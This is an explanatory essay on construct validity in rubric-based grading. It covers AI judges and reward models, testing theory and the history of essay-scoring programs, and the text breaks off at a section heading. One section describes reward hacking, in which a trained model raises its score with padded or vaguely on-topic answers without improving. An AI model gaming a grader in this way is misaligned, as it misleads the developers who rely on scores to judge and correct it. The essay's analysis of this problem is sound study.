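# When an AI Grader Rewards Surface Features: Construct Validity in Rubric-Based Grading

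## What does it mean for a grade to measure what the rubric names?

A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring an answer, with each criterion usually weighted by its importance. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays. AI developers use them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, and more recently to train them. In training, a grading program scores the model's answers against the rubric, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In each case, people read the score as a measure of some property, such as writing ability or the soundness of medical advice. That property is called the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score that way. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out the term for psychological testing.

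A grader may give an answer a higher score because it is longer, sounds more confident or contains more of the right keywords, even when it is no better. Grading one answer by hand shows where this can happen.

### A scalded hand

Suppose someone spills boiling water on their hand and asks a chatbot what to do. *Burns and scalds*, a page from the NHS, Britain's public health service, advises holding the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes and taking off any jewellery near it, but leaving anything that sticks to the burn. It advises calling 999 or going to a hospital emergency department if the burn is very large or deep, if it is on the face, genitals or bottom, or if acid, a chemical or electricity caused it. It also advises against putting creams, oils or butter on the burn. An invented rubric based on this advice might look like this.

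| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the reader to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes | 5 |
| Tells the reader to take off nearby jewellery but leave anything stuck to the burn | 3 |
| Explains which burns need emergency care | 2 |
| Recommends putting cream, oil or butter on the burn | −4 |

A minus sign means the criterion describes a fault, so a grader marks it as met when the answer commits that fault. This is easy to get backwards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes two worked examples of this point in the instructions for its AI graders.

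The other criteria in the table are presence-based, meaning an answer meets them by including something. Real medical rubrics are longer, but their criteria also tend to be presence-based. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows for medical searches. Its rubrics had a median of 12 criteria per summary, and about 70% of all criteria (28,962 of 41,180) described content to include rather than content to avoid.

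The *Assessment Glossary* from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines analytic scoring as marking each dimension separately and then combining the marks. In holistic scoring, the alternative, the grader makes one judgment of the whole performance. Analytic scoring is attractive because anyone can look up which criterion an answer lost points on.

The rubric's author, though, wants to know whether the answer is good first aid for a scald. Nobody can observe that directly, so the author substitutes four criteria that can be checked. Each criterion is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the construct. The grader's marks are a further proxy, because a mark of "met" is only a judgment that the answer meets the criterion, and that judgment may be wrong. So the score can fail to measure good first aid because the criteria don't capture it or because the marks are wrong,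 and either can happen without the other.

Surface features are properties of a text that a writer can change without changing its quality, and the usual examples are length, formatting and tone. Whether a feature counts as surface depends on what the grader is supposed to assess. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by sorting edits according to whether they change the correct verdict under a given criterion. Rewriting a passage in a more formal register should not change the verdict if the criterion is how well a claim fits its evidence, but it may if the criterion is tone.

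The size of an edit doesn't show whether the grade should change. Turning the burn advice into bullet points changes how the whole answer looks but not what it advises, while changing "20 minutes" to "2 minutes" deletes one character and makes the advice wrong. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a valid grader must give the same score after the first edit and a different score after the second. Keeping scores steady is easy on its own, since a grader that gives every answer the same score does it perfectly.

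### Programs that grade

The simplest automatic grader counts features. It might compute the number of words, the average sentence length, the number of spelling mistakes and the share of expected keywords, multiply each figure by a weight and add up the results. Developers usually choose the weights by fitting them to scores that people gave to earlier answers. NCME defines automated scoring as scoring by computer with a "rules-based approach", which describes this kind of program well. An answer's meaning affects its score only where it changes the counts. "Put butter on the burn" and "Do not put butter on the burn" produce nearly the same counts, and if "butter" is an expected keyword, both sentences earn credit for it.

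A reward model gets its standards from comparisons and doesn't need a rubric. People pick the better of two answers to the same question, and developers train the model to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual design, the gap between the two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one answer to the other. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that developers lose fine control this way, because the criteria exist only in aggregate across many choices. If the people who compared answers about treating burns knew not to put butter on a burn, the model may learn to give answers that recommend it a lower score. If they mostly picked the longer answer, it may learn to reward length. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite this tendency to overfit to length, formatting and annotators' biases as a reason to look for a different kind of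 reward.

An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade an answer, given the question and usually a rubric. It can in principle tell the two butter sentences apart, and the rubric specifies which one is the fault. Developers set up the grading in different ways. Mahmoud and colleagues put all the criteria for an answer into one request and had the judge return a short explanation and a true-or-false mark for each. *Does the Citation Matter?* sent the judge each criterion in a separate request. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. That version produced their strongest model overall, although a single rating doesn't show which criterion earned the points.

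### From marks to a score

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the score in its general form as a weighted sum: multiply each criterion's mark by its weight and add. To keep the result between 0 and 1, Mahmoud and colleagues count a fault avoided as points earned and divide by the total of all the weights with their signs removed:

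score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

For the burn rubric, the divisor is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. An answer that gets the water and the jewellery right but leaves out emergency care and recommends butter earns 5 + 3 = 8 points, for a score of 8/14, or about 0.57. Without the butter, the same answer also earns the 4 points for avoiding that fault, which raises its score to 12/14, or about 0.86.

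HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, uses a different rule. It subtracts points for faults and divides the total by only the positive points available. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps, the last of which raises any negative total to zero. The butter answer scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4 under this rule, and the corrected answer scores 0.8.

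Apart from that floor at zero, both rules rank answers to the same question in the same order, but the scores can differ widely. Mahmoud and colleagues scored one small model's HealthBench answers both ways and got 0.212 under the original rule and 0.474 under their own. Part of the difference arises because their rule gives credit for doing nothing. Replying only "I'm sorry to hear that" to the scalded user would earn 4/14, about 0.29, for not recommending butter. HealthBench's rule would give that reply zero, which seems fairer, but it would also give zero to a reply that only recommended butter.

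### From a score to a training signal

A program can grade some answers without a rubric, by checking an arithmetic answer against the known result or running code against tests. Advice on burns has no such check, so developers who want to train a model on such questions need another source of scores.

Reinforcement learning uses the grader's scores to train a model, called the policy. The policy writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the higher-scoring answers more probable. Gunjal and colleagues did this with medical and scientific questions, about 20,000 of each, using 16 answers per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers to the burn question leave out butter and score 12/14, while the other 12 include it and score 8/14. The average is 9/14. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy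 Optimization, compares each answer's score with the group's average, so the four answers without butter become more likely and the twelve with it less likely. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats. The objective usually includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. In Shan and Shao's notation, the policy maximises its average reward minus β times a measure of that drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

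The grader passes very little information to the policy. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the grader had the rubric, but the policy saw only the question and received one number per answer. If that number rises for a reason unrelated to good first aid, the policy gets the same update as if its advice had improved. This is called reward hacking, and it requires no intention to cheat. The policy raises its score while what the score stands for stays the same or gets worse.

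### Full marks for a bad answer

The answer that scored 12/14 lacks only an explanation of which burns need emergency care. If it added the sentence "Serious burns may require hospital treatment," the addition would be true and on topic, but someone with a scald across the face still couldn't tell whether their burn was one of the serious ones. A careful grader would withhold the 2 points, while a grader that looks for the topic would award them and raise the score to 14/14.

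Mahmoud and colleagues call this error topical alignment, in which the grader checks that an answer is broadly about the right topic but not that it contains the particular claim. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example where the distinction matters. A clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint will not stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help in the first sentence or two, takes away 10 for failing to direct them to emergency help, and gives 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for recommending a specific dose of clotting factor. The answer mentioned fluids and discussed dosage, but it gave no specific dose and did not tell the clinician to call for emergency help. With the dosage criterion correctly marked as unmet, the total is 7 − 10 = −3, which the HealthBench rule raises to zero.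 If the grader had credited the discussion of dosage, the total would have been 5 out of a possible 25, or 0.2.

The criterion on fluids is different because it asks only for a mention. A grader that gives 7 points for a mention has applied it correctly, and any weakness is in the criterion's wording. But an exact criterion helps little if the grader does not enforce it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* lists strong dependence on the quality of the verifier, another word for the grader, as a drawback of using rubrics as rewards.

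According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics are appealing because they break quality down into explicit criteria that a judge can assess one at a time. But the judge doesn't assess anything the criteria leave out. Suppose the burn answer now explains emergency care properly and deserves its 14/14, and we then add the sentence "If blisters form, burst them so that they can drain." The NHS page advises against bursting blisters, but the rubric has no criterion about them, so even a perfect grader would still give the answer 14/14.

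A better grader would catch the empty sentence about hospitals, but only a better rubric would catch the blisters. Testing theorists call the first fault construct-irrelevant variance, which means that something other than the construct affects the scores. They call the second construct underrepresentation, which means that the measure leaves out important parts of the construct.

The burn rubric is a simplified example, and a serious author could add a line about blisters or a general criterion against false statements. Some rubrics do have such a general criterion, but it makes grading much harder, because the grader must check every sentence for truth instead of looking for a few listed items. The rubrics that developers use for training can also be nearly as simple as this one.

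Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A language model wrote the rubric from a reference answer. Six of its seven criteria, worth 22 of the 23 points, reward content such as the formula, the recommended dose and the steps of the calculation. The seventh penalizes an answer for failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, so it too is satisfied by adding content. An answer could meet all seven criteria, also recommend a second drug that would harm the patient, and still receive full marks.

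## How does testing theory decide whether a score is valid?

A doctor can find the gap in the sodium bicarbonate rubric by reading it, but reading doesn't show how often the gap affects real scores. Reading is even less useful when the score comes from a trained model with no written standards. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI graders existed, because they wanted to score intelligence, anxiety and writing ability, which nobody can observe directly.

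Testers first judged a score's validity by comparing it with something they already trusted. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* reports that by the 1920s, they called a test valid for any outcome it estimated accurately. They usually measured this with a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no straight-line relationship and 1 when they fit a rising straight line exactly. This method suits an employer who gives applicants a wooden-block puzzle. He cares only whether the puzzle predicts how well people do the job, and he can find out by hiring some of them.

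The method works less well when the trusted measure is no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The test treats counting the dots in a drawing as a sign of rigidity. One easy-going patient counts no dots, but the psychiatrist has rated the patient rigid, partly for straightening a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. Like the psychiatrist's rating, a teacher's grade is an imperfect measure, in this case of an essay's quality.

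### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl instead treated "this test measures anxiety" as a scientific hypothesis. Suppose scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is a fact about two measurements and needs no interpretation. But anyone who claims the test measures proneness to anxiety must consider rival explanations. For example, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more because they care more about the exam.

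The two explanations predict different correlations with other measures. If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to their friends and think less efficiently under painful electric shocks. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with social class and career aims. In Cronbach and Meehl's invented results, the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with the loss of efficiency under shock, but negligibly with class or career aims. These results support the anxiety explanation and contradict the ambition one.

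Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and eventually to things people can observe. The construct gets its meaning from its place in that network. When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or somebody may have botched the experiment, so a tester can always save a favourite test by adjusting the network. Cronbach and Meehl accept this, but they put the burden of proof on the test whenever someone wants to use it, and they require fresh data for any revised theory.

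Their view implies that human judgment need not remain the standard forever. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. Thermometer readings then proved more regular than touch (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), and physicists developed a theory that explained why. People no longer use touch to correct thermometers. A grading program that disagrees with teachers might likewise be the better instrument, but its developer would need similar evidence that its scores are more regular than teachers' scores, and a theory that explains why.

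Cronbach and Meehl also wanted to estimate how valid a test was, because a yes or no gives little information. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one set of scores that is associated with the other. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, then at least 36% seems relevant. The relevant share would therefore be between 36% and 84%, though the lower bound is tentative because the test and the puzzle might share something other than creativity. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed the advice to quantify validity, so nobody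 knows how valid many popular measures are.

### The same trait by different methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) requires correlations among measures of at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. Convergent evidence is a substantial correlation between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a low correlation between measures of traits that ought to differ. People readily think to ask for convergent evidence, but discriminant evidence is also needed because a test that correlates well with everything doesn't measure any particular trait.

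One of their examples uses Mayo's data on the intelligence and effort of 166 people. The data included peer ratings and an objective measure of each trait.

| | Intelligence, peer rating | Effort, peer rating | Intelligence, objective measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, peer rating | 0.66 | | |
| Intelligence, objective measure | 0.46 | 0.29 | |
| Effort, objective measure | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

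The convergent correlations, 0.46 for intelligence and 0.40 for effort, are respectable by themselves, but the peers' ratings of intelligence correlate exactly as well with measured effort as with measured intelligence, so it is hard to claim that they measure intelligence specifically. The two ratings also correlate 0.66 with each other, while the objective measures of the same traits correlate only 0.10. Much of that 0.66 probably comes from the halo effect, in which a rater who thinks well of someone gives them high marks for everything. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices.

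A 1934 study of schoolchildren gives a starker result. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but their honesty ratings correlated only 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske read the data as showing "almost total invalidity". This was partly due to the word-association test, whose reliability for honesty was only 0.38, compared with 0.80 for the ratings.

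Campbell and Fiske place reliability, the consistency of a measure, on the same scale as validity. They define both as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods that are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Two teachers who had the same training and grade the same essays with the same rubric are using very similar methods, so their agreement is mostly evidence of reliability.

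Statisticians have since turned Campbell and Fiske's table of correlations into formal models, with mixed success. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reports that some of these models fail to converge on a solution and that distinctions between trait and method remain ambiguous.

### The word counter

A small calculation shows how little agreement can prove. Suppose two human graders each give scores that correlate 0.8 with the true quality of a set of essays. If we scale everything to have a variance of 1, each grader's score has the form

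score = 0.8 × quality + error

where the error has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the two graders' errors are independent, quality is all that their scores have in common, and the scores correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other.

Now suppose that essay length also correlates 0.8 with quality. A program that only counts words then produces scores of the same form, 0.8 × quality plus a remainder. The remainder is the variation in length that quality doesn't explain. If it is unrelated to the humans' errors, the program's scores correlate 0.64 with each human's. Someone who saw only the three correlations between graders could not tell which grader was the program.

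Hiring more people to grade the essays doesn't solve this. Averaging two human scores raises the correlation with quality to about 0.88, but a third human and the word counter would each correlate about 0.71 with that average. As the number of graders in the average grows, the correlations of an additional human and the word counter with it both approach 0.8.

The comparison can even favour the program. Suppose the humans are slightly impressed by long essays, so that each human's error correlates 0.3 with the program's remainder, and their errors are otherwise independent. The humans then correlate 0.67 with each other, but the program correlates 0.75 with each of them. The program looks like the best grader because its remainder is entirely a bias that the humans partly share.

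The word counter is also perfectly reliable, since it gives the same essay the same score every time. Williamson's *Validity of Automated Scoring* traces the division of validity into reliability and relevance to Edward Cureton, who proposed it in 1951. Relevance is how closely what a test measures matches what people use it to measure. Williamson accepts that essay-scoring programs reproduce human scores reliably and treats their validity as a further question.

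Anyone who suspected that the word counter was rewarding length could correlate its scores with word counts and get 1.0, which is conclusive discriminant evidence in this case. A program that mixed length with a dozen other features would give a lower correlation. That would be hard to interpret, because good essays are longer in this example and so even the unbiased human scores correlate 0.64 with length.

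An experiment is a better way to separate length from quality. A researcher can take an essay, write a longer version that adds nothing, have independent readers confirm that it is no better, and submit both to all three graders. The program will score the longer version higher, while the unbiased humans' scores should on average stay the same. The researcher can then weaken the argument. The humans' scores should fall, but the program's score cannot if the word count is unchanged.

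Holding quality fixed is hard because padding usually makes an essay worse. A grader is therefore wrong to give the padded version more points, but may be right to give it fewer.

Cronbach and Meehl recommended interventions of this kind to find an upper limit on a test's validity. One of their examples is coaching, for which they use a distinction from Harold Gulliksen. A rise in test scores after coaching counts in favour of the test if pupils' intellectual work in school also improves, and against it if the schoolwork doesn't improve. By that standard, a word counter would fail, because pupils who were told how it worked could raise their scores just by writing more.

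### Too much in the score, or too little

The word counter rewards length, which is irrelevant, and ignores nearly everything that makes an essay good. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick called the first problem construct-irrelevant variance and the second construct underrepresentation, and he placed both at the centre of his theory. He thought every assessment had both problems, so it is more useful to ask how much of each a test has than whether it has them.

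Messick further divided irrelevant variance into two kinds. Irrelevant difficulty lowers the scores of people who have the ability being tested, as when a test of subject knowledge uses such hard prose that poor readers fail it. Irrelevant easiness raises scores for reasons other than that ability, as when a question's format gives away the answer or a student already knows the reading passage. A preference for length can do both at once, by giving padded answers points they haven't earned and marking down correct answers that are only two sentences long.

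People can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick's example is skill at communicating mathematical ideas, which seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of "mathematical power", a broader construct in the standards that American mathematics teachers had adopted. Somebody has to define the construct before anyone can object that a feature doesn't belong in the score.

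More controversially, Messick made the consequences of testing part of validity. In his view, a harmful outcome counts against a score's validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement, as when students fail a history test because they could not follow the wording of the questions. If they fail because they don't know the history, the test may be fine, even if society may have a problem. Consequences are useful evidence partly because they help testers find faults in the measurement.

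In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: how much support there is for a given interpretation of a score, and how much there is for a given use of it. He seems right that a score can have one kind of support without the other, since it might mean just what its developer says and still be a bad basis for some decision. But whoever makes the decision needs an answer to both questions, whether or not both are called "validity."

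### From the score to a decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature offered far more guidance on how to collect evidence than on which evidence a particular case required. He proposed writing out the argument that leads from a performance to a decision, then testing the assumptions on which it rests. He developed this approach in a 1992 article and restated it at length in 2013.

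The later version of the argument has four inferences, which the burn rubric can illustrate. Scoring takes us from a chatbot's answer to a set of marks, assuming that the grader marks a criterion as met only when the answer meets it. Generalization takes us from those marks to how the chatbot would score across many similar questions and graders. Extrapolation takes us from graded answers to what happens outside the test, when people with real burns read the advice and act on it. The last inference takes us from the score to a decision, such as releasing this chatbot instead of another or using the score to train the next one.

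*Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on this framework, lists agreement between raters as evidence for generalization. Perfect agreement between two graders therefore supports only one of the four inferences. Both graders may have misread a criterion in the same way, and their agreement is not evidence of whether anyone's burn healed better.

Kane's method checks only the assumptions that someone has written down. His example was a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and he listed seven assumptions behind its use. Messick thought the method helpful but noticed that Kane had left one out. Adding up the points lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others, but a student who lacks one essential skill may struggle in calculus even with a high total.

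Weighted rubrics rest on the same assumption. Under the rule that gives credit for avoiding faults, a burn answer that never mentions cool water but gets everything else right scores 9/14, while the answer that covers cool water and jewellery but recommends butter and omits emergency care scores 8/14. Which answer should score higher is a question about first aid, and whoever chose the weights decided it, perhaps without noticing.

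### Does the quality have to cause the score?

Messick and Kane treat validity as a judgment about how well evidence supports a claim. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject this view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Evidence helps us find out whether a test is valid, but a test can be valid without it, just as a thermometer responds to temperature whether or not anyone has checked it. If the attribute doesn't exist, the test measures nothing, however well its scores correlate with other scores. Their definition excludes the social consequences of testing.

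They want researchers to study the process that leads from the attribute to the score, and to worry less about how the score relates to everything else. The word counter shows why this is appealing. Its scores correlate very closely with those of the human graders, but a brief look at how it works is enough to discredit it.

The definition given by Borsboom and colleagues is hard to apply, partly because it requires the attribute to exist. "Writing ability" may be just a convenient name for several skills, such as spelling, argument and a sense of the reader, that vary somewhat separately. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for constructs that merely summarise a cluster of behaviour. On a strict reading of Borsboom and colleagues, no essay score could validly measure such a construct, yet teachers would still have to give grades. With Kane's approach, a teacher could defend the modest claim that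 a student would do about as well on similar essays, without claiming anything about a hidden cause.

The causal requirement also seems to count too many measures as valid. Able writers may write more in the time allowed. If so, ability causes length, length determines the word counter's score, and the word counter literally meets the definition of a valid measure of writing ability. Borsboom and colleagues can reasonably reply that ability has to produce the score by the right process, and that filling pages is the wrong one. But to say which process is right, we need to know what else writing ability does and doesn't do, and this begins to look like the network of predictions they hoped to avoid.

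In practice, the two camps would often run the same experiment, such as lengthening an essay without improving it to see whether the score responds to quality or to length. Borsboom and colleagues can treat the result as a test of whether quality causes the score, while Cronbach and Meehl can treat it as a test of another prediction from the network.

### When the rubric itself is the problem

Human graders with a detailed rubric can fail the causal test too. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a Western Australian testing program in which about 200 trained raters a year graded stories by schoolchildren. The rubric had nine criteria, and seven used the same scale from 0 to 7. Rubrics often give criteria the same scale because it makes a tidy grid, but there is no particular reason to think that paragraphing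 has as many distinguishable levels as vocabulary.

The children's total scores clustered around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for all ones, all twos and all threes. About 55% of the children received the same mark on at least seven of the nine criteria. Their reading and mathematics scores did not cluster this way, so the children probably did not really fall into three groups.

Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that the pattern was a halo effect, because raters also had to make an overall judgment of each story, which could colour their marks on the separate criteria. They ran a trial with 27 raters and 632 stories in which each rater marked a single criterion, so that nine people marked each story without seeing one another's marks, but the pattern persisted. They then looked for overlap in the wording of the criteria. For example, a story with "a beginning and a complication"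 earned a 2 for form, and it would almost certainly have two connected ideas, which earned a 2 for organisation. Removing such overlaps helped only modestly.

Finally, a team compared about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart, such as three for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The humps had appeared in five successive years under the old rubric, but they appeared in none of the three years reported for the new one. Australia later based the rubric for its national writing test on the new design.

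The index of reliability fell slightly, from 0.96 with the old rubric to 0.94 with the new one. The old rubric's higher figure was partly due to raters giving a story the same mark on every criterion, which makes a rubric look more consistent than it is. Someone choosing on reliability alone would have kept the old rubric despite this fault. Cronbach and Meehl had warned in 1955 that high internal consistency can lower validity.

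The case against giving every criterion the same number of levels is good but not conclusive. The new rubric also changed some of the criteria, for instance by splitting punctuation into two, so the number of levels was not the only difference. The trial with separate raters did not entirely rule out a halo effect either, because each rater still read the whole story and could have based the one mark on a general impression. Scores can also be smoothly spread without being accurate.

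Humphry and Heldsinger's best evidence for accuracy comes from a separate study in which 20 judges compared pairs of stories. The resulting scale correlated 0.92 with scores from the new rubric. They give no equivalent figure for the old rubric, so it is unclear how much the new one improved accuracy. Comparing pairs is a different method from marking criteria, as Campbell and Fiske would want, but people read the same stories in both, so if long stories generally impress readers, that would also raise the correlation.

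## How did essay-scoring programs come to match human graders?

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* distinguishes simulating a teacher's grade from analysing what makes an essay good, and Page deliberately started with the simulation. For the time being, his program only had to predict the grade, however the teacher had arrived at it.

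Page used the term "trins", for intrinsic variables, to describe the qualities a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. Computers could not measure most trins directly, so the program measured "proxes", which approximated or correlated with them. A possible prox for apt word choice was the proportion of words in an essay that were not on a list of common words.

Clerks typed 272 essays by school students onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 proxes in each. At least four teachers had judged every essay independently. Page then used multiple regression, which finds the weights that make a weighted sum of the proxes correlate as closely as possible with the teachers' judgments. The correlation he reached was 0.71. These are some of the proxes:

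| Prox | Correlation with teachers' judgments | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number of spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Number of exclamation marks | −0.05 | 0.09 |

The weights differ from the correlations because the proxes overlap. Essays full of common words did badly, but common words tend to be short, so counting them adds little once the formula includes word length. The formula gave exclamation marks a small bonus even though essays with more of them did slightly worse. That weight was chosen because it gave the best prediction for these essays in combination with the other 29, not because anyone had decided that exclamation marks were good writing.

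For a fairer test, Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students. He published a table of the correlations among five judges (four teachers and the computer) under the title "Which one is the Computer?" Each judge's average correlation with the other four was between 0.50 and 0.57, and readers cannot tell from the table which judge is the computer.

Page also wanted to answer critics who said a computer could never grade creativity. He had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay, and refitted the program's formula for each trait. After corrections for chance and for the teachers' inconsistency, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics. He concluded that creativity had seemed hard to grade because the human ratings were less reliable for that trait.

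Campbell and Fiske's work suggests a less flattering explanation. If counts of commas and letters don't predict mechanics better than creativity, as one would expect them to, they may be predicting something common to all five ratings, such as the teachers' general impression of the essay. The teachers did distinguish between the traits to some extent, so a halo effect can't be the full explanation. But the program largely ignored word order, as Page acknowledged, and it is hard to see how it could have recognised an original idea.

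### What e-rater measured

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the GRE graduate admissions test, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) describes an early version that could extract 50 to 60 features from an essay. For each essay question, a regression picked the 8 to 12 features that best predicted human scores. The program could therefore apply different standards to two questions on the same test, even though the human graders used one rubric for both.

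In *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, Attali and Burstein (2006) considered such shifting standards a threat to validity. They also objected that the same feature could raise a student's score on one question and lower it on another. Their new version of e-rater used the same ten features for every question.

| Feature | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Faults of each kind relative to the number of words |
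| Organization | How far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph model |
| Development | The average length of the essay's parts |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are in English generally |
| Word length | The average number of letters per word |
| Topic vocabulary (two features) | Which score level's essays use the most similar words, and how similar the words are to those in top-scoring essays |

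The program finds grammatical errors by looking for pairs of neighbouring words, or of parts of speech, that are much rarer in edited text than expected. It then adds 1 to the number of errors, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm. Adding 1 avoids a statistical problem with essays that have no errors, but it also favours long essays. A 100-word essay with no errors gets 1/100, the same as a 400-word essay with three errors (4/400).

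To score organization, the program labels each part of the essay as introductory material, thesis, main idea, supporting idea or conclusion, which it learned to do from essays labelled by people. It then compares the result with a model essay that has an introduction, three body paragraphs that each make and support a main point, and a conclusion. A missing conclusion lowers the score, but a fourth main point doesn't raise it. The program measures development as the average length of the labelled parts, so an 80-word supporting idea counts as better developed than a 40-word one, even if the extra words don't support anything.

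The topic features use a list of word weights for each essay. A word gets more weight if the essay uses it often and less if many other essays use it too. The program compares this list with the combined list for the essays that humans gave each score from 1 to 6.

Finally, e-rater takes a weighted average of the ten features and rescales it so that the scores have the same mean and spread as a human grader's. Experts can set the weights, but when Attali and Burstein fitted them to human scores, organization and development generally had the largest weights. The weights of the two topic features together made up only about 15% of the total.

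Attali and Burstein tried to keep the features relatively independent of essay length. That is difficult for the organization and development features, because an essay can only get longer by having more parts or longer parts. Les Perelman of MIT, a prominent critic of these programs, reports that ETS researchers later found they could replace both features with a simple word count. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, he also objects that the vocabulary features reward "plethora" over "many", the opposite of what most guides to English prose recommend.

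### Comparing patterns of words

The Intelligent Essay Assessor, which Thomas Landauer and colleagues developed in the 1990s, relies mainly on latent semantic analysis. This technique starts with a large table of how often each word occurs in each of many passages. Mathematically compressing the table gives similar values to words that occur in similar passages. "Doctor" and "physician" get similar values even if no passage contains both. The program combines the values of an essay's words, finds the graded essays with the most similar totals and bases the new score on their scores.

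This improves on keyword matching because a student can earn credit for expressing the right idea in different words. But the method ignores word order and gets little information from words such as "not", which occur in passages on every subject. It would therefore barely distinguish advice to put butter on a burn from advice not to.

### Measuring agreement

Developers judged all these programs mainly by how well they agreed with human graders. The simplest statistic is the percentage of essays that get the same score from both graders. It has to be compared with chance agreement, because two graders who picked scores from 1 to 6 at random would agree 17% of the time and come within a point of each other 44% of the time.

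Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It compares the average squared difference between two graders' scores with the average that would result from pairing their scores at random:

kappa = 1 − (observed average squared difference ÷ average squared difference under random pairing)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a human and two programs each grade the same ten essays from 1 to 4.

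| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Program A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Program B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Program A is off by one point on three essays, so its average squared difference is 3/10, or 0.3. Random pairing would give 1.7, so kappa is 1 − 0.3/1.7 = 0.82. Program B agrees with the human on nine essays out of ten but is off by three points on the first. Its average squared difference is 9/10, and random pairing would give 2.1, so kappa is only 0.57.

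Programs sometimes agree with people better than people agree with each other. Powers and colleagues cite a 1997 study of Page's program on essays by prospective teachers, in which the median correlation was 0.65 between two humans and 0.72 between the program and a human. Attali and Burstein are mistaken in writing that this is impossible. A program can do it by sharing the humans' bias, as the word counter did, or just by making fewer random errors than a person.

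### The 2012 competition

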